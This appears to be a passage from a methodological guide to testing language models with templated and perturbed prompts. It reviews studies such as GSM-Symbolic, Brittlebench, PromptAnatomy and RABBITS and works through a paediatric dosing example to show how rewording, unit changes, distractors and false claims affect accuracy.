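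| Model | Original 100 questions | Generated questions | With irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 22.4% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |

Most models did somewhat worse on generated questions than on the originals, and accuracy varied more when the numbers changed than when only the names did. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the original questions had leaked into training data, and hypothesised that the models were imitating solutions from that data rather than reasoning.

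### The statistical criticism

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, objected that much of this could be due to chance. A score on 100 questions is imprecise. The method they use gives a 95% confidence interval of about 80% to 93% for Phi-3.5-mini's score of 88%, and that range includes the model's 82.1% on the generated questions.

The same argument applies to the variation between the 50 versions, which Mirzadeh and colleagues found striking. If a model answers each of n questions correctly with probability p, independently of the others, its accuracy has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.821 and n = 100, this is 3.8 percentage points. The reported figure for Phi-3.5-mini was 3.4 points, so its accuracy varied no more than expected by chance.

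Ivanova and colleagues tested each model separately and found that only three of the 25 did significantly worse on the generated questions, while one did significantly better. Two of those four results may be unreliable, because the results for Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B on the generated questions are identical to those of their instruction-tuned versions, despite large differences on the original questions. The identical results could be a copying error. Taken together, the results for all 25 models are weak evidence of a real decline.

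Even a real decline could have come from the slot values. In one template, the solver is given a total number of toys and the numbers of three kinds, and must work out how many bouncy balls there are. The original answer was 14, but the template allows only answers from 85 to 200, so it can't reproduce the original question, and its sums are harder. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would complete all three calculations correctly 82.1% of the time with the template's ranges and 86.6% with ranges closer to the original. This 4.5-point difference is almost as large as the model's overall drop of 5.9 points, though it comes from a single template.

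Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the models, all open-weight. Their analysis accounted for some templates being harder than others and for versions of the same template not being independent. Only eight models showed a significant change. The generated questions also contained larger numbers overall than the originals, and after adjusting for number size, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight.

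Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that the dispute was partly about what reasoning means. In their view, a model that truly understood a question would answer every renamed version of it correctly, so its answers shouldn't vary like flips of a weighted coin. They accepted that their results weren't significant under their critics' assumptions. Their argument should persuade a tester to some extent, because a model that gets the dose right for one patient and wrong for another with the same weight has a defect, whatever its average score. But it doesn't resolve the doubt about their evidence that most models did worse on new questions than on old ones.

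Template builders should compare the generated values with those in the original prompt. If the dosing template replaced 20 kg with weights such as 23.7 kg, accuracy might drop only because the multiplication had become harder.

### The irrelevant clause and later models

The drop with an irrelevant clause survived the statistical criticism. Ivanova and colleagues found it significant for all 25 models.

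*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a forum post about tests of GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 run in March 2026, challenges the original study's finding that irrelevant clauses lower accuracy. Apple, where most of the original team worked, hadn't released its questions with irrelevant clauses, so the testers had Claude Opus 4.6 write new clauses for 945 generated questions. At first, accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. The testers then had GPT-5.5 check the clauses, and it judged only 117 of them truly irrelevant. On the questions with those clauses, no model's accuracy fell by more than two points, which is within the range of chance.

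Many of the rejected clauses were ambiguous. If a question gives a price and adds that the item cost €12 last month, a reader may wonder which price to use. By contrast, adding that some of the boys and girls are siblings does not change a count of the children.

GPT-4o is the most informative case because the testers used the version that was current when the original study appeared. Its drop also disappeared after the filtering, so progress in models can't be the whole explanation. Ambiguous questions probably caused many of the apparent failures.

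This evidence is also limited, because the clauses may differ from the original ones and 117 questions are too few to rule out a small effect. A second model judging the clauses kept 36% of them instead of 12%, though the drop was not significant there either. GPT-5.5 might also have removed clauses that were tempting but fair. The kiwi question seems fair, since a small kiwi is still a kiwi and the models that subtracted the small ones were wrong. The results suggest that the original study exaggerated the weakness and that these later models are rarely misled by clearly irrelevant clauses.

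### Uniform phrasing

A large set of prompts can contain little variation. The 5,000 generated questions in GSM-Symbolic come from 100 templates, and the 120 dosing prompts contain only four wordings of one problem. A model that misreads phrasing B may fail 30 tests for the same reason.

A result can also depend on the tester's choice of phrasing. Długosz and colleagues tried four other prompt formats on the eight models whose accuracy had changed significantly. Two formats used ordinary language and two asked for a short computer program. For five of the eight models, the difference in accuracy between original and generated questions was no longer significant in any of the new formats. However, Llama 3 8B became much less accurate with the two ordinary-language formats and often returned an empty answer.

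The simplest remedy is to have several phrasings written from the start, preferably by different people. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) describes a generator that expresses each logic problem in six ways. The tester should also report results by phrasing, so that the effect of one bad wording isn't mistaken for a general weakness in the model.

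### Hidden cues to the answer

A model can answer a generated prompt correctly for the wrong reason. In the same logic problems, the model has to decide whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a formula, and it can score deceptively well by answering "yes" too often. The test therefore requires a model that answers "yes" to provide an assignment that works, which a program can check.

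The dosing template has a similar problem. The correct dose is 500 mg for three of the six weights, and every prompt states 500 mg as the maximum, so a model that always copies the maximum gets 60 of the 120 prompts right. A model that always ignores the maximum gets 80 right (67%) because it answers correctly for 12, 20, 48 and 50 kg, but it overdoses every patient above 50 kg.

Adding more weights would change these percentages but wouldn't remove the problem. It's better to report accuracy separately for weights below, at and above 50 kg. The model that copies the maximum then scores 0% below 50 kg, and the one that ignores the maximum scores 0% above it. Before running any template, a tester can calculate what such simple strategies would score and use that as the baseline instead of zero.

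The way the program makes false statements can also create cues. SelfPrompt's sentence about Turing playing in the "logic" position on a team sounds absurd even to someone who has never heard of Turing, so a model may label it correctly without knowing anything about him. In a medical test, a model needs more knowledge to spot a disease replaced with another disease than one replaced with a city.

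### Leakage into training data

If a model's training data included the test prompts, a high score may show only that the model memorised them. This risk is greater when templates are public. Mirzadeh and colleagues published their templates and generated questions, so later models may have trained on both.

Fresh slot values protect against memorised answers. A model that has learned to answer "200 mg" whenever it sees the dosing question will fail when the weight changes to 37 kg. A team can keep its seed private and draw new values for each round of testing. It can also compare accuracy on published and fresh values. A drop on the fresh values suggests memorisation, provided the new numbers are no harder to calculate with. GSM-Symbolic had trouble meeting this condition.

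New slot values don't help if the model has learned the procedure a template requires. After seeing enough dosing prompts, it may learn to multiply any weight by ten and cap the result at 500. That is useful if real prompts have the same form, but the score is then weak evidence of how the model would handle a drug with a minimum dose or two different rates.

Mirzadeh and colleagues made harder questions by adding clauses to their templates. For example, they added a third price per minute to a question about the cost of a phone call, and then also a discount for bills above $10. Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy fell from 82.1% to 64.8% with one extra clause and 44.8% with two, while GPT-4o's fell only from 94.9% to 93.9% and 88.0%. The researchers then trained Phi-3.5-mini on 10,000 questions generated from 50 templates with one extra clause. It improved slightly on other templates with one extra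 clause but got worse on those with two.

The experiment used different templates for training and testing, so it doesn't measure how much a model gains when the test templates leak. It suggests that practice on one structure may not carry over to a harder one. A team should therefore keep some templates private and write new ones with different rules, as well as changing the numbers in the old ones.

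## Changing the wording while keeping the meaning

Prompts from one template vary in their facts, but users also vary in how they write. A nurse may mistype a word, put the question first or call a drug by its brand name. The tester can imitate this by rewriting a source prompt in ways that shouldn't affect the answer. In the dosing example with a 20 kg patient, the model should still answer 200 mg after each change.

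### Six general changes

Six kinds of rewriting suit almost any domain:

| Change | Rule | Dosing example | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | Swap, drop or double letters in a fixed share of words | "in a hopsital ward" | The error changes a number or unit |
| Synonyms | Replace words from an approved list | "should the patient receive" | The new word is a different technical term |
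| Paraphrase | Have a language model reword the prompt | "Give 10 mg for each kg, but never more than 500 mg" | A limit or condition disappears |
| Sentence order | Move a sentence that doesn't depend on its neighbours | The dosing rule comes before the patient | "It" or "then" now refers to something else |
| Layout | Change line breaks, lists, spaces or quotation marks | Weight, rate and maximum on separate lines | The layout carried meaning, as indentation does in Python |
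| One part of the prompt | Delete or reword that part only | No mention of the hospital ward | The part contained a fact that determines the answer |

A program can prevent many of these faults by protecting the text that determines the answer. In the dosing prompt, this includes the numbers, the units and the words "up to a maximum of". *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a large study of how rewording affects benchmark scores, exempts equations and other mathematical expressions from its typing-error rule for the same reason.

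Short, common words need protection too. Romanou and colleagues had a model check 2,400 of their riskiest changes, and it found only five that damaged the question. In some of these, the program had split a phrase such as "greater than" or deleted a word such as "of" or "to". Deleting such a word would do more harm in a financial prompt, where "the rate fell to 3%" and "the rate fell by 3%" could both become "the rate fell 3%".

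Meaning is harder to preserve in a paraphrase because the whole sentence changes. Suppose a contract requires payment within 30 days of receiving the invoice. If a paraphrase says "within 30 days of the invoice", the period may now start on the date printed on the invoice. A program can check that the paraphrase still contains "30 days", but a person has to check whether it changes when the period starts.

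### Synonyms that are different technical terms

In careful medical usage, a dose is the amount a patient takes at one time, while a dosage also covers how often and for how long. A general thesaurus may still list the two words as synonyms. If a synonym rule changes a question about the dose to "What dosage should the patient get?", a model could reasonably reply that the prompt doesn't say how often to give the drug, and the test would wrongly flag that reply as a failure.

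Every specialised domain has pairs of words that look interchangeable to outsiders:

- In medicine, a heart attack is a blockage of the heart's blood supply, while in a cardiac arrest the heart stops pumping.
- In law, robbery involves taking something by force or threat, while burglary involves entering a building unlawfully to commit a crime.
- In finance, revenue is what a company takes in before it subtracts its costs, while earnings usually means what is left afterwards.
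- In programming, authentication checks who a user is, while authorisation checks what that user may do.

Automatic similarity measures can score two technical terms as close even when their meanings differ. These measures often rely on the contexts in which words appear, and "hypertension" (high blood pressure) and "hypotension" (low blood pressure) appear in much the same contexts. The safest approach is to let the program replace only ordinary words, such as "get" with "receive". If the tester also wants to vary technical terms, an expert should approve each pair and state where the replacement is valid.

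### How much rewording lowers accuracy

Early studies found severe effects. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PromptRobust*, created 4,788 adversarial prompts for eight tasks, including sentiment analysis, translation and mathematics. They changed the instruction that told the model what to do and left the individual examples alone, so one bad instruction could spoil the answers to a whole dataset. They used seven methods, most of them borrowed from earlier research on attacks. Replacing words lowered performance by 31% or 33% on average, depending on the method, while typing errors lowered it by 17% or 21%. (The paper's text gives 39% for word replacement, which doesn't match its own table.)

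Vicuna, a small open model, lost 69% of its performance on average, while GPT-4 lost only 8%. However, GPT-4 had an easier test. Searching for damaging prompts required so many queries that Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-4 with prompts they had found for ChatGPT. Their results are now mainly of historical interest, since they come from a deliberate search for failures in the models of 2023.

Brittlebench is closer to an ordinary test. Romanou and colleagues applied each change once without searching for the most damaging version. They tested eight models on six sets of multiple-choice questions, which covered science, mathematics, logic and general knowledge. The changes included typing errors, deleted short words, five quotation marks at each end of the prompt, and paraphrases that GPT-4o wrote. This table shows how many percentage points of accuracy five of the models lost when the prompt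 contained no worked examples:

| Model | Original accuracy | Typing errors | Short words deleted | Quotation marks added | Sentence structure paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 4.3 | 4.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 9.3 | 8.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.1 | 4.6 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.3 | 6.2 | 21.6 | −1.8 |

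The paper's headline figure, a drop of about 21%, appears to come from adding quotation marks to prompts for the smallest Llama model. The added marks barely affected the two commercial models. Typing errors worsened every model's results, but each word had a 50% chance of an error, a much higher rate than most professionals produce. A team with access to real prompts should measure their error rate and use a similar one in its tests.

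Paraphrasing did little harm to the performance of any of these models except GPT-5, which Romanou and colleagues ran with minimal reasoning. This is only partly reassuring because, as they point out, a language model's paraphrase may standardise the wording and so make the question easier. Paraphrases written by people in a hurry might have a larger effect.

Small wording changes can have a large effect when combined. Romanou and colleagues applied two changes in succession to questions for Qwen3 8B, and some pairs lowered its accuracy by about 45%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped only slightly. For Claude Opus 4.5, it reduced the average drop in accuracy on three of the most damaging changes from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

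Rewording can also change which model scores higher. A single change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. A ranking counts as altered even if only two closely matched models swap places, so this figure makes the effect look larger than it is. The finding also excludes the commercial models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and none of the six open-weight models has more than 70 billion parameters. It still gives teams a good reason to compare models on several wordings before choosing one. Both commercial models date from 2025, so the results may not hold for later models.

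### Separating hard questions from sensitive ones

A model can score 75% because a quarter of the questions are too hard for it, or because its answers change with the wording. Romanou and colleagues separate the two using variance. Let Y be 1 when an answer is correct and 0 when it is wrong. Across all questions and all versions of each question:

Var(Y) = variance of the questions' average scores + average variance within a question

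The first term is large when some questions are consistently harder than others. The second is large when the model gets the same question right in one wording and wrong in another. The brittleness score is the second term divided by the total.

If a model answers one question correctly in all four versions and another in only two of four, its accuracy is 75% and the total variance is 0.1875. The variance within each question is 0 for the first and 0.25 for the second, which averages to 0.125. The brittleness score is this average divided by the total variance, or 67%. In Brittlebench, wording accounted for roughly half of the variance for most open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones.

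The brittleness score is easy to misread without the accuracy next to it. If a model answers 100 questions in four versions each and gets one of the 400 answers wrong, its accuracy is 99.75%, but its brittleness score is about 75%, because that single error accounts for all of the variance. Romanou and colleagues also ran each prompt only once, so some of what they attribute to wording may be random variation between runs.

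### Which part of the prompt is most sensitive

Long prompts contain text with different jobs. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are All Prompt Components Value-Neutral?*, present PromptAnatomy, a method that uses a language model to sort each sentence of a prompt into one or more of five parts:

- the role, such as "You are a medical expert"
- the directive, which is the main instruction or question
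- additional information, such as background and constraints
- the output format
- examples

They then changed one part at a time in prompts for biomedical questions, translation, password strength and code generation. They put special characters inside words, swapped in synonyms, deleted words, rewrote sentences, or deleted the whole part. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and three open-weight models with 12 to 70 billion parameters.

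Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in the preprint of the same paper, give the average failure rates before any filtering of the prompts:

| Part changed | Special characters | Synonyms | Rewritten sentence | Whole part deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | 60.4% | 59.7% | 59.9% | 84.7% |
| Additional information | 54.8% | 55.2% | 56.0% | 61.8% |
| Output format | 52.8% | 53.6% | 54.0% | 54.6% |
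| Examples | 52.7% | 53.2% | 53.7% | 54.8% |
| Role | 52.2% | 51.8% | 53.0% | 53.4% |
| Control group | 54.2% | 54.7% | 54.7% | 61.4% |

The models failed 54% to 61% of the time on the control group's prompts, which kept every meaningful part intact, so most of the failures probably had nothing to do with the changes. Only changes to the directive clearly raised the failure rate above the control group's. Rewording it added five or six percentage points. Deleting it added 23 points, but that doesn't test rewording, because a model can hardly follow an instruction that has been removed.

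Zheng, Li and colleagues also conclude that additional information is more sensitive than other parts of the prompt, and that changes of meaning do more harm than changes of form. The averages give little support to either claim. Additional information was at most 1.3 points above the control group, and special characters in the directive did slightly more harm than synonyms. The synonyms came from NLTK, a general language toolkit, even for the medical prompts, so some may have changed the question's meaning.

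They report higher failure rates for a filtered set, the 20% of changed prompts whose perplexity rose most. This filter keeps the prompts that look least natural, whereas SelfPrompt's used perplexity to remove clumsy sentences. That may help someone who wants to find failures, but it makes the filtered results a poor guide to everyday use.

A tester can still learn from the method, because changing one part at a time shows where a failure comes from. The directive is the sensible place to start. The tester must also decide whether each deletion leaves the answer the same. Removing "in a hospital ward" from the dosing prompt is harmless. Removing "in mg" makes "0.2 g" an acceptable answer too. Removing the maximum dose changes the problem, even though the answer for a 20 kg patient happens to stay at 200 mg.

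### Brand and generic drug names

Patients often write "Tylenol" where a medical exam would use the generic name "acetaminophen". *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces RABBITS, a test that replaces generic names with brand names in questions from two medical benchmarks, MedQA and MedMCQA. A model should give the same answer to both versions of a question.

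The swap looks like a job for a simple search-and-replace program. RxNorm, the US National Library of Medicine's drug vocabulary, gave the team 2,271 generic names and 6,961 brand names. But some brand names are ordinary words, such as "today" and "perform", and physicians who read the first set of swapped questions found many other faults:

- The brand contained several drugs, but the generic name referred to only one of them.
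- The program replaced half of a combination, turning "trimethoprim/sulfamethoxazole" into "proloprim/sulfamethoxazole".
- The brand was a veterinary product.
- The brand was a cream, but the patient in the question was receiving the drug through a vein.
- The "drug" was a substance that also occurs in the body, such as insulin or calcium.
- The "drug" was also part of a normal diet, such as caffeine.

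The team used language models to filter the list and suggest brand names, and a physician chose one brand for each generic drug, which left 525 pairs. Two physicians then reviewed the new questions and removed those that were still faulty or ambiguous. The final test has 726 questions. This example shows why a domain-specific swap needs expert review, even when an official vocabulary supplies the names.

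The 23 models lost about four percentage points on average. GPT-4o fell from 90.4% to 87.4%, a net loss of 21 questions. Claude 3 Opus fell from 86.1% to 81.6% and Llama 3 70B from 76.6% to 69.7%, while Gemini 1 Pro improved by four points. Some of the baseline scores are hard to believe, since GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 97.3%, well above GPT-4o. All the models date from June 2024 or earlier, so the size of the effect on current models is unknown.

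The cause is unclear too. The larger models mostly knew which brand and generic names referred to the same drug, matching them with more than 97% accuracy in a separate quiz. Gallifant and colleagues suspect that the models had memorised the original questions, and found that 99% of MedQA's test questions and 34% of MedMCQA's overlapped with a public training dataset. But accuracy fell more on MedMCQA, which suggests, if anything, that memorising a question made a model less sensitive to the swap.

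Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026) suggests another possible cause. Generic names often reveal the type of drug through an ending such as "-pril" or "-olol". In a study of Olmo 3, an open Ai2 model, answers about 12% to 18% of the drugs seemed to depend on such clues. For another 51% to 59%, the model showed little sign of knowing anything specific about the drug. Brand names usually lack these endings, so replacing a generic name with a brand name may also remove a hint. The test is still fair, because a patient who uses the brand name needs the right answer, but a failure may reflect missing knowledge rather than confusion about names.

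Medical training doesn't necessarily make models more consistent when the wording changes. Gallifant and colleagues found that two versions of Llama 3 8B with further training scored 80% and 85% on the original questions but lost 14 and 15 points after the swap. The base model scored 60% and lost seven points. *CLINIC* (2025), a multilingual healthcare benchmark, similarly found medical models less consistent than large general ones, although they coped well with misleading changes to questions.

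The scoring program must also accept both the generic and brand names of a drug. In *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of the mental health treatments that models recommend, replies that mentioned the antidepressant sertraline used its brand name, Zoloft, 16.5% of the time when the prompt came from a clinician and 35.3% when it came from a patient. A program that searches only for "sertraline" would miss some correct answers, more often for patients.

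### Professional terms, lay terms and abbreviations

A lay-language rule replaces a professional term with the words a member of the public would use, such as "high blood pressure" for "hypertension". The model should give the same answer, perhaps in simpler words. CLINIC includes colloquial language among its robustness tests.

Lay terms are often broader than the clinical terms they replace. "Epigastric pain" is pain in the upper middle of the abdomen, but "stomach ache" doesn't specify the location. If the diagnosis depends on the location, the correct response is to ask where it hurts, and a test based on the original diagnosis would wrongly mark that response as a failure. The tester can either choose a lay phrase that keeps the location, such as "pain just below my ribs, in the middle", or change the expected response to a request for the missing information.

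Abbreviations have the opposite problem, because one short form can stand for several long ones. "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve. In finance, "PE" can mean private equity or the ratio of a share's price to its earnings. Abbreviating a term is therefore safe only if the rest of the prompt leaves one reasonable reading. Expanding an abbreviation carries the same risk, since the program has to pick the right long form.

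### Units

Changing "20 kg" to "44 lb" slightly changes the patient's weight, because 44 lb is 19.96 kg. The dosing rule then gives 199.6 mg with an accurate conversion, or exactly 200 mg with the common approximation of 2.2 lb per kg. A test that accepts only one of these doses would fail a model that used the other conversion.

The test should accept any answer within 1% of 199.6 mg, which allows both answers as well as the 198 mg that results from counting a pound as 0.45 kg. This tolerance shouldn't apply to the maximum dose, though. A patient who weighs 111 lb weighs 50.3 kg, so a model that ignores the maximum would give 503.5 mg. That is within 1% of the correct 500 mg, but it is an overdose under the stated rule. The program should accept small differences in the conversion but reject any answer above 500 mg.

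Changing the units also adds a step to the calculation, so if accuracy falls, the model may have misunderstood the prompt or made an arithmetic error. An exact conversion, such as 20 kg to 20,000 g, makes the arithmetic easier and needs no tolerance for rounding. Testing both exact and inexact conversions helps to separate the two causes.

Other domains also have exact and inexact conversions. Basis points convert exactly into percentage points, but a sum in euros has no fixed value in dollars because the exchange rate varies. "One month" isn't always 30 days, which can matter for a legal deadline. A kilobyte may be 1,000 or 1,024 bytes depending on the convention, so the prompt has to state which one applies.

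### Legal citations

Lawyers can cite the same decision in several ways. "Brown v. Board of Education, 347 U.S. 483 (1954)" and "Brown v. Board of Education, 74 S. Ct. 686 (1954)" refer to the same ruling, as published in two series of court reports. A perturbation rule can replace one citation with the other, and the model's answer about the ruling should stay the same.

Shortening a citation is riskier because it can make the prompt ambiguous. The US Supreme Court issued a second decision called Brown v. Board of Education in 1955, about how to carry out the first, so a prompt without the year and volume number may not identify which decision the user means. For statutes, a program often can't work out one form of a citation from another. For instance, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 begins at section 2000e of title 42 in the US Code. The tester therefore needs a checked table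 of equivalent citations, like the table of drug names in RABBITS.

### Variable names in code

If a program calculates a dose from a variable called `weight`, renaming the variable to `w` throughout should not change what the program returns. A model that explains the code should therefore give the same explanation, and a model that completes it should produce code that passes the same tests.

Plain search-and-replace is also unsafe for renaming variables. It can change `weight` inside a longer name such as `weight_limit`, or inside text that the program displays. The new name may already belong to another variable, and other files may rely on the old one. A tool that analyses the code's structure can avoid most of these errors, and running the program on a few inputs after renaming will catch many of the rest.

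Variable names also contain hints, as drug names do. Changing `max_dose` to `x1` doesn't affect what the program does, but it makes the program's purpose harder to see. This is a fair test for a model that has to work with badly written code. The tester should report it separately from a change such as `max_dose` to `maximum_dose`, which keeps the hint.

Brittlebench shows that rules for altering ordinary text can break code. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, changes to words lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 47.6% to 1.8% and that of Qwen3 32B from 37.2% to 0.9%. The models had copied the errors into their own code, for example by writing `numbe r` instead of `number`. Romanou and colleagues note that the logic was often still sound, but a stray space inside a name stops the code from running. The drop in accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how well a model understands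 programmers who make typing errors. A useful version of the test would add errors only to the description of the problem and leave every name in the code unchanged.

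## Changing the content of a prompt

Testers need to change a prompt's facts as well as its wording, because users leave out details, mention irrelevant ones and repeat false claims. Most of these changes fall into four categories. In each example below, the source prompt is about a six-year-old who weighs 20 kg and should get a 200 mg dose.

| Category | Rule | Dosing example | Expected behaviour |
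|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive fact changed | Change a fact that determines the answer, then recalculate | "weighs 24 kg" | 240 mg |
| Irrelevant detail added | Add a detail that can't affect the answer | "The child's mother weighs 70 kg" | Still 200 mg |
| False claim added | Add a claim that the prompt's own evidence contradicts, with or without an authority behind it | "The head of the ward says this works out at 300 mg" | Still 200 mg |
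| Needed fact removed | Delete a fact that nobody can do without | The prompt gives no weight | Ask for the weight |

A program can't sort changes into these categories from the text alone. Both weights in the table are in kilograms, and only the specification's list of facts that determine the answer shows that the mother's weight doesn't affect it.

### Changing a decisive fact

The tester changes one fact, leaves the rest of the prompt alone and recalculates the answer. Raising the child's weight from 20 to 24 kg gives a dose of 240 mg. Lowering the maximum from 500 to 150 mg gives 150 mg. Raising the maximum from 500 to 600 mg leaves the dose at 200 mg, because that dose is below both maximums. Whether a change is decisive depends on the other values in the prompt, so the program should calculate both answers before it labels a change as decisive.

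Models that check numerical claims read a claim and some evidence, then decide whether the evidence supports the claim. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) reports tests in which a changed number in the claim reversed the correct verdict. Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and standard extra training for the task got fewer than 10% of these cases right. The models always received the correct evidence, so a failed search for sources can't explain the result. The paper attributes the errors to the extra training, which it says taught the models to confirm claims based on how they look instead of comparing them with the evidence.

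### Why a model can pass every invariance test

*NumPert* (2025) includes the opposite kind of change, altering the numbers in false claims so that the claims stay false. Large models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash typically got more than 90% of these right. These scores are weaker evidence of fact-checking ability than they seem, because a program that answered "false" to every claim would score 100%.

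The same problem affects every invariance test, because a model that gives one fixed answer to all prompts passes every pair. Checking that the answer to the source prompt is correct helps only a little, because if every source prompt describes a 20 kg child, a model that always answers "200 mg" gets them all right. A real model could behave like this if it had memorised the answer or ignored the numbers.

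Tests with decisive changes catch this model but miss a different one, which reacts to any number it finds. The following table shows how three simple strategies would do:

| What the model does | Prompt reworded | Weight changed to 24 kg | Mother's weight added at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers 200 mg | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Applies the rule to the last weight in the prompt | Pass | Pass | Fail (500 mg) |
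| Applies the rule to the patient's weight | Pass | Pass | Pass |

A team should therefore build both kinds of perturbed prompt from the same source prompts and count how often the model passes both. Separate averages for the two tests could hide the problem, since a model might pass them on different source prompts.

### Adding an irrelevant detail

Irrelevant details usually distract models more when they contain numbers. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) tested models on mathematics problems with unrelated sentences inserted. Sentences without numbers hardly affected most models, but sentences with numbers clearly lowered accuracy, except in four commercial models, which lost only a little. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the most accurate model before the insertions, fell from 94.1% to 84.5%. In the dosing prompt, "The child likes drawing" is therefore a weak test, while "The child's mother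 weighs 70 kg" is harder because it adds a second number in the right unit.

The added detail also has to be irrelevant, and many of the clauses added in later tests based on GSM-Symbolic were not. This is hard to ensure in medicine. "The child had a kidney infection last year" does not affect the stated dosing rule, but kidney disease can affect how the body handles a real drug, so a model that answers 200 mg and suggests checking kidney function is giving a careful answer. The tester should either have an expert approve every added detail or accept answers that add a sensible warning.

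Irrelevant text is common in medical records. *Medical large language models are easily distracted* (2025), which introduces a test called MedDistractQA, notes that software for transcribing consultations can add stray remarks to a patient's notes. In *Evaluating the performance and fragility of large language models* (2025), adding irrelevant medical-sounding sentences to questions in the style of the neurosurgery board exam lowered the accuracy of every model tested. Accuracy fell most on questions about diseased tissue. Extra medical training didn't reliably help models ignore the distraction. Both papers date from spring 2025, so their results may not hold for current models.

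Finance offers a way to guarantee that a change is irrelevant to the calculation. Larsen, Laurent and colleagues (2026), in *V-FiLLM*, generate accounts for invented companies and build each question as a tree of calculations. For example, a company's operating income is its revenue minus the cost of its goods, minus its operating expenses. The program evaluates the tree to get the answer, so it also knows exactly which cells of the table the answer uses. It then damages only the other cells, in one of four ways:

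- It empties them, as when a company files incomplete accounts.
- It fills them with absurd values, such as −1, a trillion or the word "ERROR".
- It replaces digits with similar characters, such as 5 with S, as scanning software sometimes does.
- It swaps rows between other companies.

The program can also add irrelevant text to the question, such as market rumours. Changing numbers in cells that the answer doesn't use lowered the accuracy of open-source models by up to 47 percentage points, and the imitation scanning errors reduced accuracy the most.

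This method guarantees the correct number, but not that giving the number without comment is the best response. An analyst who finds "ERROR" in a table of accounts might reasonably give the figure and add that the table looks damaged, so the scoring program should accept the figure with or without such a comment. A tester can use the same method in the dosing prompt by adding a table of ten patients. The dose must stay the same when the tester changes the weight of any patient other than the one being dosed.

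### Adding a false claim

The dosing prompt can include a false claim in several forms. The user can state it plainly ("This works out at 300 mg"), attribute it to someone senior, or build it into a question, such as "Since the dose is 300 mg, how many 100 mg tablets does the child need?" The answer "three" relies on the false claim without stating a dose. The model should correct the dose to 200 mg, which takes two tablets.

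The claim must contradict something the prompt has already settled. "The head of the ward says the maximum is now 150 mg" doesn't qualify, because the head of a ward may be entitled to lower the maximum. A model could reasonably answer 150 mg or ask which maximum applies. A false claim about what follows from the rule is safer for the test, because ten times 20 is 200 regardless of the speaker's authority.

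### False claims in public-health questions

Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications*, compared false claims with lay language. They took 100 items from each of three datasets:

- PubMedQA asks questions about biomedical research, with the answers "yes", "no" and "maybe".
- MedQA contains clinical exam questions with four options.
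- A set of tweets about Covid-19 vaccines asks whether each tweet is in favour, against or neutral.

The false claims were statements that fact-checkers had marked as unsupported by evidence, including some from a set of Covid-19 misinformation. A program matched each item with a claim by text similarity, giving more weight to rare words that both texts shared. It put the claim at the start of the prompt and added a note that the claim was unsupported. For the lay-language version, a program replaced medical terms with everyday ones from a consumer health vocabulary. Any reading passage that came with an item kept its original wording.

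These are the results for the four models, all of them small. The last two columns give 95% confidence intervals for the scores on source prompts and on prompts with a false claim:

| Model | Source prompts | False claim added | Lay terms | Interval, source prompts | Interval, false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.7% | 67.3% | 68.0% | 64.2–74.6% | 61.8–72.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 57.7% | 45.3% | 55.0% | 52.0–63.1% | 39.8–51.0% |
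| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.0% | 54.0% | 58.7% | 54.4–65.4% | 48.3–59.6% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 66.0% | 58.0% | 66.0% | 60.5–71.1% | 52.3–63.4% |
| Average | 63.4% | 56.2% | 61.9% | n/a | n/a |

On average, false claims lowered scores by 7.2 percentage points and lay terms by 1.4. In Zhao and Yang's table, the intervals for source prompts and false claims overlap for every model except Mistral 7B, although Zhao and Yang write that they don't overlap.

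The effect could still be real despite the overlap, because both scores cover the same 300 questions and a paired comparison is more sensitive. GPT-4.1 Nano changed about 58 answers and got 24 fewer right. If the claims had made no difference, answers should have changed from wrong to right about as often as from right to wrong, and a net loss of 24 would occur less than 1% of the time. Qwen2.5 7B changed a similar number of answers and got 18 fewer right, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B got only seven fewer right, which could well be chance. The drop is probably real for three of the models, though the paper's argument doesn't establish it.

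The cause of the drop is less clear. On average, the models lost about 12 points on the tweets, 6 on the research questions and 3.5 on the exam questions. Zhao and Yang suggest that the tweets were more vulnerable because they came without a passage of evidence or a list of clinical options. But the text matching may also have found more relevant claims for the tweets. One tweet in favour of a vaccine came with the claim that natural immunity is always better than immunity from vaccines, and all four models then misjudged the tweet. By contrast, a research question about survival after lung cancer surgery came with an almost unrelated claim about who gets a place in intensive care, though three models still changed their answer from "yes" to "maybe".

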